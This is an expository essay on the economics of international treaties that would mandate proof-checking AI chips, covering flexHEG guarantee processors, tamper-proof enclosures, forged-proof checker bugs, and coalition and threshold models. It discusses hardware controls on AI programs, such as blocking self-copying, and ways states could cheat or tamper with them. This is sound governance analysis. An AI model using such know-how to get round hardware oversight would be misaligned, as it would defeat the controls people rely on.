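# Free-riding, holdouts and participation thresholds in international agreements on proof-checking hardware

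## What the hardware mandate asks of states, and why a state might stay out

An international agreement on proof-checking hardware is a proposed way to limit the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. Member states would require powerful AI chips, and perhaps other dangerous machines such as military drones, to verify a formal proof of safety before running a program or taking an action. Devices that do this are called proof-checking hardware, and a hardware mandate is a state's legal requirement that covered devices on its territory do it. No state has such a mandate, and no treaty requires one.

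The hardware mandate faces a free-rider problem. If the hardware made AI safer, people everywhere would benefit, including people in countries that had paid nothing for it, and no world authority could make those countries pay. Economists and political scientists have long studied the same problem in agreements on pollution and arms. Much of their work applies here, but it helps to know first what a state would be agreeing to.

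### How a machine checks a proof

The proposal is based on proof-carrying code, a technique George Necula set out in a 1998 thesis. A programmer ships a program with a formal proof that it obeys a stated rule, for example that it never writes outside its own memory. A small program on the receiving machine, the proof checker, goes through the proof step by step and rejects it if any step fails. The user therefore does not need to trust whoever wrote the code, as *A formally verified compiler back-end* (2009) notes in defining the technique. Checking a proof takes little computation, though finding one can be very hard. One checker for Metamath, a formal language for mathematics, is 300 lines long.

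A small working example comes from Linux. Users can load small programs into the kernel, the core of the operating system, if an automatic analysis finds them safe. The analysis is crude, and it rejects some programs that are safe. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) describes a program that writes two blocks of data into a space of 800 bytes. If the first block takes *u* bytes, the second takes at most 800 − *u*, so the two always fit. But the kernel bounds each quantity separately, calculates that the total might reach 1,600, and rejects the program. Two research projects have added a way round this, in which the user supplies a proof that the total cannot exceed 800 and a checker in the kernel verifies it. The proof for this program has 33 steps and takes up 852 bytes.

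That moves all the trust onto the checker. Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in the checker from one of those projects, some of which let a forged proof through, so that the kernel would accept an unsafe program. They wrote a replacement and proved it correct, though users must still trust the compiler and the part of the kernel that specifies what must be proved. This matters to a state considering a mandate because any flaw in the common checker would be present in every member's chips.

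### Provable contracts

In *Provably safe systems* (2023), MIT physicist Max Tegmark and AI researcher Steve Omohundro proposed extending the technique from programs to physical actions. Their "provable contract" is a formally stated rule that secure hardware checks before it allows an action, such as a drone taking off or a DNA synthesizer starting a job.

Tegmark and Omohundro want the law to require every provider of sufficiently powerful hardware to build it so that it runs only programs proven to obey rules stored in the chip, much as drug regulators require companies to show that a medicine is safe before they sell it. For example, the rule in a data-centre chip might be that no program may copy itself to another machine. A company that wants to run a new AI program on the chip submits it with a proof that it never does so. The chip checks the proof against that exact program and rule,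 and runs the program if the proof is valid. If the proof is missing, has a gap or was written for an earlier version of the program, the chip does not start the program, regardless of who owns the chip or how urgently they need the result. Other contracts would govern changes to the rule itself, for instance by fixing a voting procedure.

Tegmark and Omohundro doubt that the programs that pass such checks will generally be neural networks, because the insides of a language model look too messy to verify. They hope AI will instead help turn what a network has learned into ordinary code with a proof attached, and they expect little loss of performance. If they are right, a state that joins will have some engineering to do, but if they are wrong, it could lose most of its AI industry while outsiders keep theirs. It is also unclear how to state formally the rule people most care about, that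 a system should not cause a catastrophe.

Existing law is far from requiring any of this, and neither current policies on large AI models nor the main pending US bill on chip security involves checking a proof. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that European, American and British policies on large AI models all relied on companies' own figures for the computing power they used. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that the American Chip Security Act would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for exported AI chips, and that congressional leaders had agreed by early December 2026 to attach it to the annual defence bill.

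### The nearest engineering proposal

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. Manufacturers would seal each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor, which sits between the AI chip and the outside world. The guarantee processor can read everything that goes in or out, sign statements about how the AI chip has behaved, and block the AI chip from working. Trying to open the enclosure wipes the secret keys inside and can also blow tiny fuses that permanently disable the AI chip. The device might need a firmware update about every three months to keep running. Whoever signs the updates controls the rules, and that could be the owner alone or a quorum of states.

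Petrie and colleagues mostly have in mind checks that are simpler than proofs of safety, such as checking where a chip is or how much computation went into training a model. But the guarantee processor can run general-purpose logic, so a proof checker could presumably be one of its rules. *Mathematical Foundations for Peer-to-Peer Lattice Computation* (2026) sketches, as future work, a chip that checks a proof of a modest algebraic property before its firmware runs.

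FlexHEG is still a design. Ansari classes on-chip metering, including the flexHEG version, as technically plausible but lacking a working prototype. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, estimate that if manufacturers built the mechanism into new chips, those chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in frontier AI development. For years after the first states joined, there would still be a large stock of chips without the mechanism.

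A full agreement would reach well beyond the chip. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, work through what members would have to require:

- Chip designers would adopt a common, openly published security design, or let foreign experts go through an existing one choice by choice.
- Factories would accept cameras and resident observers from each major bloc. Overseers would take perhaps one finished device in a thousand for extensive testing, which gives a 63% chance of catching a batch of 1,000 doctored ones.
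- Data centres would register their chips, including older ones without the mechanism, and open their doors to random inspections.

Aarne and Petrie would probably exempt consumer graphics cards. They think small amounts of unregistered computing power are tolerable because the most dangerous models need far more.

### What a state pays and what it gets

Nobody knows what the hardware would cost. Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that the extra cost would become a significant burden at 1–2% in ordinary circumstances, 5% where regulation demands it, and 20% with high-level political support. The actual overhead could be higher or lower than these thresholds. Ansari points out that no published study has worked out how much performance is lost when a guarantee processor handles all of a chip's traffic.

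Lost sales may worry chip-making states more. Nvidia, the leading AI chip designer, opposed the location checks in the Chip Security Act. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, the company feared that overseas customers would stop trusting its products and that it would lose market share. But on 30 November 2026 it announced, as Faisal reported, that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to adopt software that can track its processors for American government audits. A chip that can block its owner's programs should be harder to sell than one that reports its location, at least while a rival sells chips without that feature.

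Inspection costs money too, and exposes secrets. *Tracking AI Chips*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examines the much simpler task of locating exported chips, which involves no observers inside factories. It describes the cost of that task as "feasible but non-trivial".

Dependence on a foreign design is the hardest drawback to measure. Aarne and Petrie note the suspicion that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards, and a state could reasonably fear the same of a guarantee processor. One remedy is to have two rival blocs each make a processor and to lock the device whenever their outputs disagree. Aarne and Petrie think the proposal could remain viable despite the extra expense, even if overhead rose from 5% to 10%. Using two processors addresses hidden flaws but does less about overt control. If chips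 stop working without a signed update, a state that does not hold a signing key has given others partial control of its data centres. Petrie and colleagues consider it an advantage that even the most powerful states could not easily abandon such an agreement, but a government deciding whether to join might well see that as a reason to stay out.

Adopting the hardware also has benefits, some of which go to the adopter alone. Ammann and Dalrymple, in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, expect verifiable chips to make customers readier to trust AI systems, simplify compliance with regulation, and protect intellectual property. A state might want the hardware for these reasons even without a treaty. The main benefit, though, is a lower chance that somebody loses control of a powerful system or uses one for mass harm. Because such harm would cross borders, other states would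 benefit from this protection too.

Suppose there are *n* similar states, that a mandate costs the state adopting it *c* (after subtracting its private benefits), and that each mandate gives every state, including the adopter, a benefit *b* in reduced risk. If *b* is larger than *c*, each state adopts the mandate whatever the others do. If *c* is larger than *nb*, the mandate is not worth adopting anywhere. The problem arises when *b* < *c* < *nb*, because all the states would be better off if they all adopted it, but each would be better off leaving it to the others.

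### Free riders, holdouts and cheats

Free riders and holdouts are easy to confuse, but they stay out for different reasons. A free rider wants the agreement to succeed but gets the safety without joining and would rather not pay. If the mandate cost nothing, it would have no reason to refuse. A holdout gains from being outside. It may host uncertified industry, meaning firms that make, sell or run covered hardware without the proof checks, and that business grows as other states restrict theirs. Or it may be waiting for someone to pay it to join. Cheaper hardware would do little to persuade it to join. States will often have both motives.

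A state that openly refuses to join also differs from one that signs and then secretly builds chips without the mechanism or tampers with the chips it has, because it breaks no promise. Registries and tamper-proof enclosures are meant to stop cheating, and would make it difficult if they worked, but they don't constrain a state that never signed. Tegmark and Omohundro hope that networks of provable contracts could "completely eliminate social dilemmas" by making each participant bear the harm it causes others. That is at least conceivable among participants, but it doesn't explain why a state would become one. Petrie and colleagues also concede that any state able to make chips could leave gradually by going back to producing ordinary ones.

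### Consent, and agreements that enforce themselves

Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it. The United Nations Security Council can bind states without their consent in matters of peace and security, but the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, can each veto its decisions.

An agreement therefore has to be self-enforcing, which means that each member prefers to join it and keep to it although no outside authority can compel it. The term is easy to misread here, because the chips really would enforce rules automatically. They would enforce them on programs. Whether a government goes on requiring such chips is a separate matter and depends on what it stands to gain. (Economists test an agreement by asking whether any member would do better to leave and any outsider to join, and the theory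 of coalitions starts from there.)

### Two games

Whether a state has reason to stay out depends heavily on the nature of the danger, as two simple games show. In both, states A and B each choose whether to impose the mandate. Imposing it takes 3 units off a state's payoff, before counting any benefits. Each cell gives A's payoff, then B's. The numbers are only illustrative.

Suppose first that safety adds up, so that each mandate brings both states a benefit of 2.

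| | B mandates | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| **A mandates** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **A does not** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If B mandates the hardware, A gets 2 by staying out and 1 by mandating it too. If B does not, A gets 0 by staying out and −1 by mandating it alone. Staying out is better for A either way, and likewise for B, so both end up with 0 when they could have had 1 by both mandating it.

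Now suppose that one uncertified data centre anywhere is enough to cause the disaster. If only one state adopts the mandate, it achieves nothing, but if two do, each state gets a benefit of 4, the same total as before.

| | B mandates | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| **A mandates** | 1, 1 | −3, 0 |
| **A does not** | 0, −3 | 0, 0 |

This is a coordination game. If B mandates the hardware, A does best to mandate it too, so an agreement between them would hold without penalties. But it is also stable for neither state to mandate it, because either would be worse off doing so alone. With these numbers, A should go ahead only if it thinks B is at least 75% likely to follow.

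In the coordination game, good verification may be nearly all the states need, since each wants to comply once it is confident that the other will. Petrie and colleagues seem to have a similar situation in mind when they write that major governments would want such confidence before regulating their own industries. In the prisoner's dilemma, however, proof that B has complied gives A no reason to follow, because A still does better by staying out.

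Which game fits better probably depends on the state. If Aarne and Petrie are right that small amounts of unregistered computing power are tolerable, a minor outsider does little damage and can free-ride. A major chip producer knows that it could undo the whole arrangement by staying out, which pushes the leading powers towards the coordination game. Commercial gain can push them back. If the lone outsider in the second table earned 2 units from uncertified industry that had moved to its territory, it would prefer staying out (2) to joining (1), and the coordination game would become a prisoner's dilemma.

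## Theory: why voluntary coalitions tend to be small

An agreement between two states either holds or it doesn't, but when there are more states, some can join while others stay out. Economists study how many will join with a model they first used for cartels. Firms in a cartel raise the price by limiting their output, and a firm outside the cartel can charge the higher price without limiting its own. In much the same way, a state that stays out of an agreement on pollution or AI hardware can benefit from the members' restraint without accepting the same limits.

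Harstad (2024), in *On International Cooperation*, traces the model to research on cartels by Claude d'Aspremont and colleagues in 1983. Michael Hoel (1992), Carlo Carraro and Domenico Siniscalco (1993), and Scott Barrett (1994) applied it to environmental treaties and reached pessimistic conclusions. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett found that such treaties can do little good when many countries share the problem.

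### Joining and leaving

The game has two stages. First, each state decides whether to join. Then the members choose the policy that maximises their combined payoff, while each outsider maximises its own. An agreement is self-enforcing if it is internally stable (no member would gain by leaving) and externally stable (no outsider would gain by joining). A state considering either move assumes that no other state will join or leave, but expects the members to adjust their policy.

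When a state leaves, the remaining members stop taking its interests into account and do less, so the state that left loses some safety. This is the only punishment in the model. The threat is credible because the members are doing what is best for themselves, but it is often too weak to keep states from leaving.

### At most three

Suppose there are *n* identical states, and each chooses how much computing power, *x*, to bring under the mandate. Every unit gives each state a benefit *b*. A state's cost is *kx*²/2, so the first data centres are cheap to certify and each further one costs more.

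A state acting alone adds coverage until the cost of one more unit, *kx*, equals its own benefit, *b*, so it covers *b*/*k*. A coalition of *m* states counts the benefit to all its members, so each of them covers *mb*/*k*. In a coalition of ten, each member covers ten times as much as it would alone.

If one member leaves, it goes back to covering *b*/*k* and saves

(*k*/2)[(*mb*/*k*)² − (*b*/*k*)²] = (*b*²/2*k*)(*m*² − 1).

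But it also loses *b* for every unit by which the world's coverage falls. Its own coverage drops by (*m* − 1)*b*/*k*, and the other *m* − 1 members each cut back by *b*/*k*, so its loss is

2(*m* − 1)*b*²/*k*.

The state stays if the loss is at least as large as the saving, which simplifies to (*m* − 1)(*m* − 3) ≤ 0. This condition fails for any coalition of more than three states, because the saving grows with the square of *m* while the loss grows only linearly. A member of a three-state coalition is indifferent between staying and leaving, and the usual convention is that it stays.

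The condition does not depend on *b* or *k*, so in this model a fourth member would not join even if proof checks were cheaper or governments came to believe that AI is more dangerous than they had thought.

*The economics of international agreements* (Barrett 1995), a report for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, gives an example with ten countries. Each gets a payoff of 3,800 if they all act alone and 20,000 if they all cooperate. In the stable agreement, three members get 4,600 each and the seven outsiders get 6,200 each. An outsider that joined as the fourth member would get 5,600, so none of the seven wants to join. The agreement achieves about 12% of the total gain that full cooperation would bring over acting alone.

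### When members move first

In that calculation, who acts first doesn't matter, because an outsider covers *b*/*k* whatever the members do. It does matter if extra safety is worth less when there is already a lot of it, because outsiders then do less as members do more. In Barrett's 1994 paper, the members move first, knowing how outsiders will respond. Members can then do a little less and leave some of the work to outsiders, which should make membership less of a sacrifice.

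This version allows larger coalitions. Rubio and Ulph (2006) report in *Self-enforcing international environmental agreements revisited* that self-enforcing agreements in Barrett's simulations had between two members and every country, depending on the numbers assumed. But the large agreements appeared where they were least useful. Barrett explains in the FAO report that when many countries share a problem, most of them will sign only if full cooperation is hardly better than no cooperation.

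The simulations were also flawed because they allowed a country's emissions to fall below zero. Sartzetakis and Diamantoudi (2002), in *Stable International Environmental Agreements*, solved the model algebraically instead. They found that with five or more countries, a stable agreement has two, three or four members, and that their welfare is close to the lowest that members could have in an agreement of any size. *Self-Enforcing Environmental Agreements and International Trade* puts the limit at three members, provided every country still emits something.

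That proviso leaves some room for larger agreements in which countries cut their emissions to zero. *A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation* (Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long, 2021) still lists Rubio and Ulph's analysis, in which members move first, among the ways around the small-coalition result. The hardware equivalent of zero emissions would be a state with no uncertified computing, which isn't far-fetched because a strict mandate would require it.

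### A mandate among ten states

The three-member limit also depends on how costs rise. Karp and Simon (2012), in *Participation Games and international environmental agreements*, prove that with linear benefits the limit holds whenever marginal cost rises at a constant or increasing rate. If marginal cost rises at a decreasing rate, a stable coalition can be any size. A hardware mandate might have costs of this second kind, because a state that has already paid for certified chip designs and proof-writing tools could probably extend them to another data centre without much extra difficulty.

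In the simplest such case, a state either has the mandate or doesn't. In an invented example with ten equal states, certifying its hardware costs a state 4.5 and gives every state, itself included, a benefit of 1. No state would certify alone, but members acting jointly will do so once there are at least five of them, because each mandate is then worth at least 5 to the group and costs 4.5.

| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | Total |
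|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 27.5 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 6 | 33 |
| 9 | 4.5 | 9 | 49.5 |
| 10 | 5.5 | – | 55 |

The stable coalition has five states. If one left, the other four would drop their mandates, and the state that left would get 0 instead of 0.5. A sixth state has no reason to join, because it gets 5 outside the coalition and would get only 1.5 inside. With this coalition, all the states together get half of the maximum possible payoff.

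If the danger is worse, so that each mandate is worth 2 to every state, three members are enough to make certification worthwhile, and only three join. The total rises to 46.5, but full participation would produce 155, so the share achieved falls from 50% to 30%. Cheaper hardware can make states worse off overall. If the benefit stays at 1 and the cost falls from 4.5 to 2.5, the coalition again shrinks to three and the total drops from 27.5 to 22.5.

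Building policy on that last result would be a mistake, because it depends on a particular rule, that the coalition's size is the cost divided by the benefit, rounded up. Karp and Sakamoto (2018), in *Sober optimism and the formation of international environmental agreements*, derive the same rule for a similar game but show that it need not hold under other cost functions. They reject the general claim that states cooperate least when cooperation is most valuable. Karp and Simon also find cases in which cheaper technology increases membership.

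The example also leaves open which five states join. There are 252 possible groups of five, and every state would rather be an outsider, because outsiders get ten times as much as members. Barrett raises the same difficulty about the model in general. Governments could easily spend years waiting for one another to join.

The five-state coalition also depends on the other four states giving up if one leaves. Petrie and colleagues want it to be hard for states to abandon the hardware. But if four states had already locked themselves in, a fifth could stay out and still enjoy the safety they provided. A treaty could avoid this by delaying everyone's obligations until enough states had joined.

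### Thresholds and weakest links

So far, each mandate has added as much safety as the last. Suppose instead that a catastrophe will happen unless at least eight of the ten states have mandates, and that averting it is worth 8 to each state. A mandate still costs a state 4.5. If exactly eight have mandates, each of them gets 3.5, and any one that dropped its mandate would cause the catastrophe and get 0. All eight will therefore keep their mandates, even if each considers only its own interests.

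*Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (Barrett, 2013) finds that a treaty can easily coordinate countries if they know where the threshold is and avoiding catastrophe is worth much more than it costs. When the net benefit is lower, treaties typically achieve only modest emissions cuts. Uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be doesn't change these results, but uncertainty about where the threshold lies normally causes coordination to collapse.

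Even a little uncertainty about the threshold can remove a state's incentive to have a mandate. Suppose the states know only that the threshold is either eight or nine, with equal probability. The eighth and ninth mandates then each remove half the risk. Removing half the risk is worth 4 to a state, half of the full 8, which is less than the 4.5 it saves by dropping out, so no state acting for itself will have a mandate. Barrett and Dannenberg describe a dividing line of this kind, with success predicted on one side and failure on the other, and they tested it in laboratory experiments.

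Deciding jointly can undo some of the damage. A coalition of nine states could still be stable in this example, because if one left, the other eight would rather give up than lose 4.5 each for an even chance of safety. But if the threshold is equally likely to be any number from one to ten, each mandate cuts the risk by 10 percentage points, which is worth 0.8 to every state. Safety is then additive again, so six states join and a 40% chance of catastrophe remains.

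The extreme threshold is the weakest-link case, in which one outsider can undo everyone's safety. If all ten states must have mandates for any of them to get the 8, they face the same coordination game as in the two-state example, but getting started is harder with ten players. A state that has to commit before seeing what the others do should go ahead only if it thinks there is at least a 56% chance that all nine others will commit too. If the others decide independently, it must be about 94% sure of each one. The agreement also fails if even one state can earn more than 3.5 from uncertified industry.

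Barrett (2000), in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, warns against taking too much comfort from games like this. Many international problems are coordination games, which states can solve without an outside authority, but it doesn't follow that states can solve a prisoner's dilemma.

### Which shape fits AI hardware?

How directly the small-coalition results apply probably depends on the harm. They apply fairly directly to fraud, hacking and ordinary accidents, which look roughly additive. These should become less common as more of the world's computing power runs only programs with valid proofs.

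For the most dangerous systems, a threshold seems more plausible. If Aarne and Petrie are right that small amounts of unregistered computing power are tolerable, the risk depends on whether enough uncertified hardware remains in one place to build or run such a system. Nobody knows how much is enough, and the amount would fall as algorithms improved. This kind of uncertainty makes coordination collapse in Barrett's model. Better estimates of how much computing power a dangerous system needs could therefore help an agreement to form, in addition to their technical use.

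If one uncontrolled system anywhere could cause a global disaster, the problem is a weakest-link one, but only among states able to host such a system, and there may be very few of them. A coalition of three states would be a much better result if those three had most of the world's computing power than if it were spread evenly over two hundred countries. We can't use the standard model to predict whether those three would join, because it assumes that all states are identical.

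### Repeated play

Real treaties often have far more than three members. Economists call this mismatch between theory and practice the "paradox of international agreements". A large treaty can still be consistent with the model if it requires little more than its members would have done anyway. But critics have also challenged the model's assumptions, including that states play the game only once.

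Governments would face the choice every year. Suppose all ten states in the example have mandates and threaten to abandon them permanently if anyone defects. A defector gets 9 for one year and nothing after that, while a loyal member gets 5.5 every year. Staying loyal is better for any state that values next year's payoff at 39% or more of this year's. Barrett's FAO report puts this threshold at 50% in the model with quadratic costs, however many states there are. Most governments are presumably at least that patient.

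The threat is not credible. After one state defects, the other nine can still get 4.5 each per year by carrying on, and they would lose that by punishing the defector. They would be tempted to overlook the offence, and the defector would know it. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, therefore counts a punishment as credible only if the states carrying it out could not do better as a group by letting the offender off. In the ten-state example, this brings the limit back down to five. Barrett finds that the limit varies widely, from fewer than three countries for some problems to more than 200 for others, but agreement among 200 is possible only when there is little to gain from it.

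Karp and Sakamoto offer a more hopeful model, in which any member can reopen negotiations at any time. States soon abandon a small agreement because they might get a better one, or be among the free riders next time. They keep a large agreement if they doubt that new talks would quickly produce another as good. Patient states can therefore reach an effective agreement after a series of failures, as long as they believe that success is possible but difficult. The model needs no implausible threats, but its outcome depends on what governments happen to believe.

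In repeated play, states may also join a treaty and then cheat. Barrett argues that a treaty able to deter states from leaving can also deter cheating, because the worst a cheat can do is behave like an outsider. Harstad thinks compliance may be harder to secure than participation, because the other members keep complying until they notice the cheating. Proof-checking hardware would help with Harstad's problem if it exposed violations quickly, but Barrett considers refusal to join the real constraint.

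### Asking for less

The standard model assumes that members do everything in their joint interest, but they could agree to do less. Harstad shows that if each member gives the other members' benefits only a fraction *w* of the weight it gives its own, the largest stable coalition has 1 + 2/*w* members. That is three members when *w* is 1, five when it is a half, and nine when it is a quarter.

Surprisingly, each of the nine members of the shallow agreement does as much as each of the three members of the deep one, so together they achieve three times as much. By Harstad's formula, what each member does beyond its own self-interest is proportional to *w*(*m* − 1), which equals 2 in all three cases. Colombo and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in a model that runs over time, where looser agreements attract more members and leave countries better off, but don't last as long.

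This is an argument for starting with something easier than a full proof of safety, such as checks on chip locations or the size of training runs. The argument is weaker if the danger has a threshold, because a broad agreement on easy rules might never reach that threshold.

### Unequal and farsighted states

Differences between states often make the stable coalition smaller, according to Harstad, but they also let some states pay others to join. Suppose one of the ten states is much more worried than the rest and values each mandate at 5. It will certify its own hardware without an agreement, since 5 is more than the cost of 4.5. Each of the other states would lose 3.5 by certifying (the cost of 4.5 less its own benefit of 1), so the worried state can pay it between 3.5 and 5 and both will gain. It could afford to do this with all nine.

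Payments work less well when several states are worried, because each would prefer the others to pay. Barrett (2000) argues that this happened with the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on ozone-depleting chemicals. Compensating poor countries turned the problem of cutting emissions into one of getting rich countries to contribute. Payments may be harder still to arrange with AI, because the state most in need of persuading may be a rival, and few governments would want to subsidise a rival's chip industry.

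States may also look further ahead than the model allows. A state thinking of leaving might expect others to follow. Harstad considers the case where states can leave but never return. With quadratic costs, a coalition of three is stable as before. Four is not, because one state can leave and the other three will stay. But five is stable, because if one state left, another would soon follow and only three would remain. The same reasoning makes eight, 13 and 20 stable.

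In the ten-state example, farsighted states could sustain full participation. If one left, others would follow until only five remained, and the first to leave would get 5 instead of 5.5. Full participation therefore depends on a small loss being enough to deter departure. It also depends on every government predicting the whole chain of departures, and on members never readmitting a state that left, which is hard to imagine when they would benefit from its return.

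### Fairness

Some governments might join because they think it wrong to let others carry the burden. Harstad reports a model in which such altruism enlarges the coalition if it affects the decision to join, but can shrink it if it affects only how much states do afterwards, because outsiders take advantage of generous members. Harstad's own models omit such motives on the grounds that they are harder to observe in international policymaking than in daily life. The motives would also have to be strong, because in the ten-state example, once five states have joined, any other state loses 3.5 by joining, which is seven times what each of the five gains from the agreement.

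## Theory: clauses that wait for enough members

In the ten-state example, a sixth state stays out because the treaty goes ahead without it. A minimum-participation clause is meant to change that by suspending all members' obligations until a set number or share of states has ratified. According to *Minimum Participation Rules with Heterogeneous Countries* (Weikard, Wangler and Freytag, 2014), almost all environmental treaties have such a clause.

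### Making every state pivotal

In the example, certification costs a state 4.5, and each mandate gives every state a benefit of 1. Suppose the treaty takes effect only when all ten states have joined. If nine have ratified, the tenth gets 10 − 4.5 = 5.5 by joining. If it refuses, it gets 0, because the treaty does not take effect and there are no mandates to free-ride on. The same is true of every other state, so each is pivotal, meaning that its refusal alone keeps the treaty from taking effect.

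The clause also removes the risk of ratifying first. A state that ratifies while others hold back loses nothing, because its obligations never start. In the weakest-link game, a state had to be at least 56% sure that all the others would commit before it did so itself. With a clause that requires ten members, it needs no such confidence, because ratifying can never leave it worse off. *Reaching for the Threshold*, a study of treaty ratification published in October 2025, presents such clauses as a response to uncertainty about whether other states will cooperate.

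Lower thresholds give less protection against free-riding. If the treaty needs only eight states, a state that expects exactly seven others to ratify should join, because its payoff would be 3.5 instead of 0. But if it expects eight others to ratify, joining would lower its payoff by 3.5. Each state therefore has a reason to wait and hope to be one of the two that the treaty doesn't need.

### Would the other nine wait?

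The states that wrote a clause can rewrite it. If the tenth state refuses to join, the other nine are supposed to give up and get 0. They could instead agree to go ahead, which would give them 4.5 each and the refuser 9. A state that expects this stays out, because it would get only 5.5 by joining.

The same reasoning undermines a clause that requires nine, eight, seven or six members. It stops applying at five, because four states would each lose 0.5 by going ahead, so they really would give up. But a clause that requires five members only produces the coalition that would have formed anyway.

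In *International Climate Change Agreements*, part of its 2001 assessment, the UN's climate science panel, the IPCC, doubted for this reason that such threats would be credible in the vast majority of cases. The panel added that treaties usually end up with more members than the minimum, so the clause can't be what keeps each of them in. It thought these clauses may do more to coordinate states than to give them a reason to join.

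If the danger itself has a threshold, states may only need to coordinate. Suppose catastrophe follows unless eight states have mandates. Seven states would pay 4.5 each and get nothing for it, so they would have no reason to go ahead without an eighth. This makes it credible that a clause requiring eight members would be enforced. Such a clause is least credible where each mandate adds to safety however many other states have one, which is also where free-riding is worst.

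Even then, the nine might prefer to wait for the tenth. In Kováč and Schmidt's *A simple dynamic climate cooperation model* (2019), states that fail to agree can try again in the next period. In the ten-state example, nine states that sign now get 4.5 each every year. If they wait a year for the tenth, they get nothing this year and 5.5 each every year after. Waiting is better if they value a payoff next year at more than 4.5/5.5, or about 82%, of the same payoff this year. If they do wait, refusing only delays the tenth state's own 5.5 by a year.

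Most governments are probably patient enough to wait one year, but negotiations can take much longer. If states value each year's payoff at 95% of the previous year's, the nine would wait just under four years. They would wait less if delay were dangerous, and a 14% chance each year of permanently losing the opportunity, perhaps because ordinary chips had spread too widely, would be enough to make them go ahead at once. So the more urgent the danger, the less a holdout needs to fear that the others will wait for it.

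The threat also depends on the nine expecting the refuser to join next year, because they will not wait if they think it will refuse again. With the same 95% figure, any coalition of five to ten states can be stable in this model, and which one forms depends on which one governments expect. A state might therefore get others to stop counting on it by building a reputation for refusing.

Kováč and Schmidt's basic model also rules out a temporary agreement. If the nine could adopt the mandate provisionally while they waited, they would get 4.5 each and the refuser would get 9, so the refuser would have little reason to join quickly. A version of their model that allows short-term agreements still produces large coalitions, but they acknowledge that the results are sensitive to how such agreements work, and they suspect the same is true of real negotiations. A provisional mandate seems quite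 likely for AI hardware, because governments that thought uncertified computing dangerous would find it hard to defend doing nothing for a year.

### Who sets the threshold?

So far the clause has come from nowhere. Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice (2003), in *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Treaties*, make it part of the game, which has three stages:

1. All the states, including any that don't plan to sign, agree unanimously on the minimum number of members.
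2. Each state decides whether to sign.
3. States set their policies, with the treaty in force only if enough of them have signed.

Because states look ahead, we work backward from the last stage. In the ten-state example, members certify their hardware at stage three if they have reached the threshold. At stage two, a threshold of five or more attracts exactly that many members, because each of them is pivotal and any further state would lose 3.5 by signing. Choosing the threshold at stage one therefore determines the size of the coalition.

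This helps to explain why a state that would like to free-ride might agree to a clause that prevents it from doing so. Without a clause, five members get 0.5 each and five outsiders get 5 each. With a clause requiring ten members, everyone gets 5.5, so even the states that would have stayed out gain 0.5. But if certification cost 5.5 instead of 4.5, six states would join without a clause and the four outsiders would get 6 each. Full participation would give them only 4.5, so any state confident of being an outsider would reject a clause requiring ten members.

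Carraro and colleagues find that the states settle on a partial coalition, held together by the clause. All of the states may support the clause even though some don't intend to sign. For example, suppose everyone knows that two of the ten states will never sign. Those two would get 8 each under a clause requiring eight members, but only 5 each from the five-member coalition that would form without it, so they vote for the clause. The other eight would get 3.5 each with the clause. Without it, five of them would get 0.5 each and three would get 5 each, an average of about 2.2, so a state that doesn't know which group it would be in also prefers the clause. A government's support for a high threshold is therefore poor evidence that it means to join.

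The model assumes that a treaty lapses if it misses its threshold. But in this example, seven states could still get 2.5 each by going ahead, so the doubts about credibility apply here too.

A high threshold has another drawback because some governments will fail to ratify for reasons of their own. If each of ten states has an independent 90% chance of getting the treaty through its legislature, a clause requiring all ten succeeds only 35% of the time. A clause requiring eight would succeed 93% of the time if every state tried to ratify, though some would now be tempted not to. Black, Levi and de Meza (1993), in *Creating a good atmosphere*, studied where to set the ratification level for a climate treaty and found that the best level changes fairly little with circumstances. They also found, more surprisingly, that a treaty's prospects may be better when there are many countries, possibly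 because individual failures average out. If a hundred states each had the same independent 90% chance, the chance of at least 80 ratifying would be above 99%.

### Exemptions and payments

States can also free-ride by bargaining over the clause. Weikard and colleagues find that, among unequal countries, requiring everyone to participate would be efficient, but a country with enough bargaining power may get a rule that lets it stay out. In the ten-state example, one state might announce that its legislature will never ratify and that it will accept only a clause that requires nine members. The others would get 4.5 each by giving in and 0 if the talks collapsed. If they believe the announcement, they will probably give in, and the holdout will get 9.

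A holdout could also demand money. If the nine are sure to go ahead without the tenth state, its membership is worth 1 to each of them, so they would pay it at most 9 in total. It would accept anything above 3.5, the amount it loses by joining. But if they are sure to give up without it, its signature is worth 5.5 to each of them, or 49.5 altogether. A more believable clause gives the last state a stronger reason to join, but also lets it ask for more. (It has 5.5 of its own to lose if the bargaining fails, which should limit its demands.)

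Some clubs can set a minimum number of participants and also compel the other members to take part. Harstad (2006), in *Flexible Integration?*, asks whether some members of a body such as the European Union should be free to cooperate more closely without the rest. This flexibility works better when members differ a lot and cooperation has little effect on outsiders. Proof-checking hardware would have large effects on outsiders, which is a point in favour of states acting together. Harstad's more general system adds a mandatory participation rule to the minimum participation rule. A hardware treaty could set a minimum, but it would have no authority to make the remaining states take part.

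### Short agreements as a penalty

Battaglini and Harstad (2016), in *Participation and Duration of Environmental Agreements*, propose a threat that members could carry out and still have a treaty. In their model, countries cut emissions and invest in green technology. For AI, the equivalents would be limits on uncertified computing and investment in certified chips and proof-writing tools. The treaty sets the limits but leaves each state to decide how much to invest.

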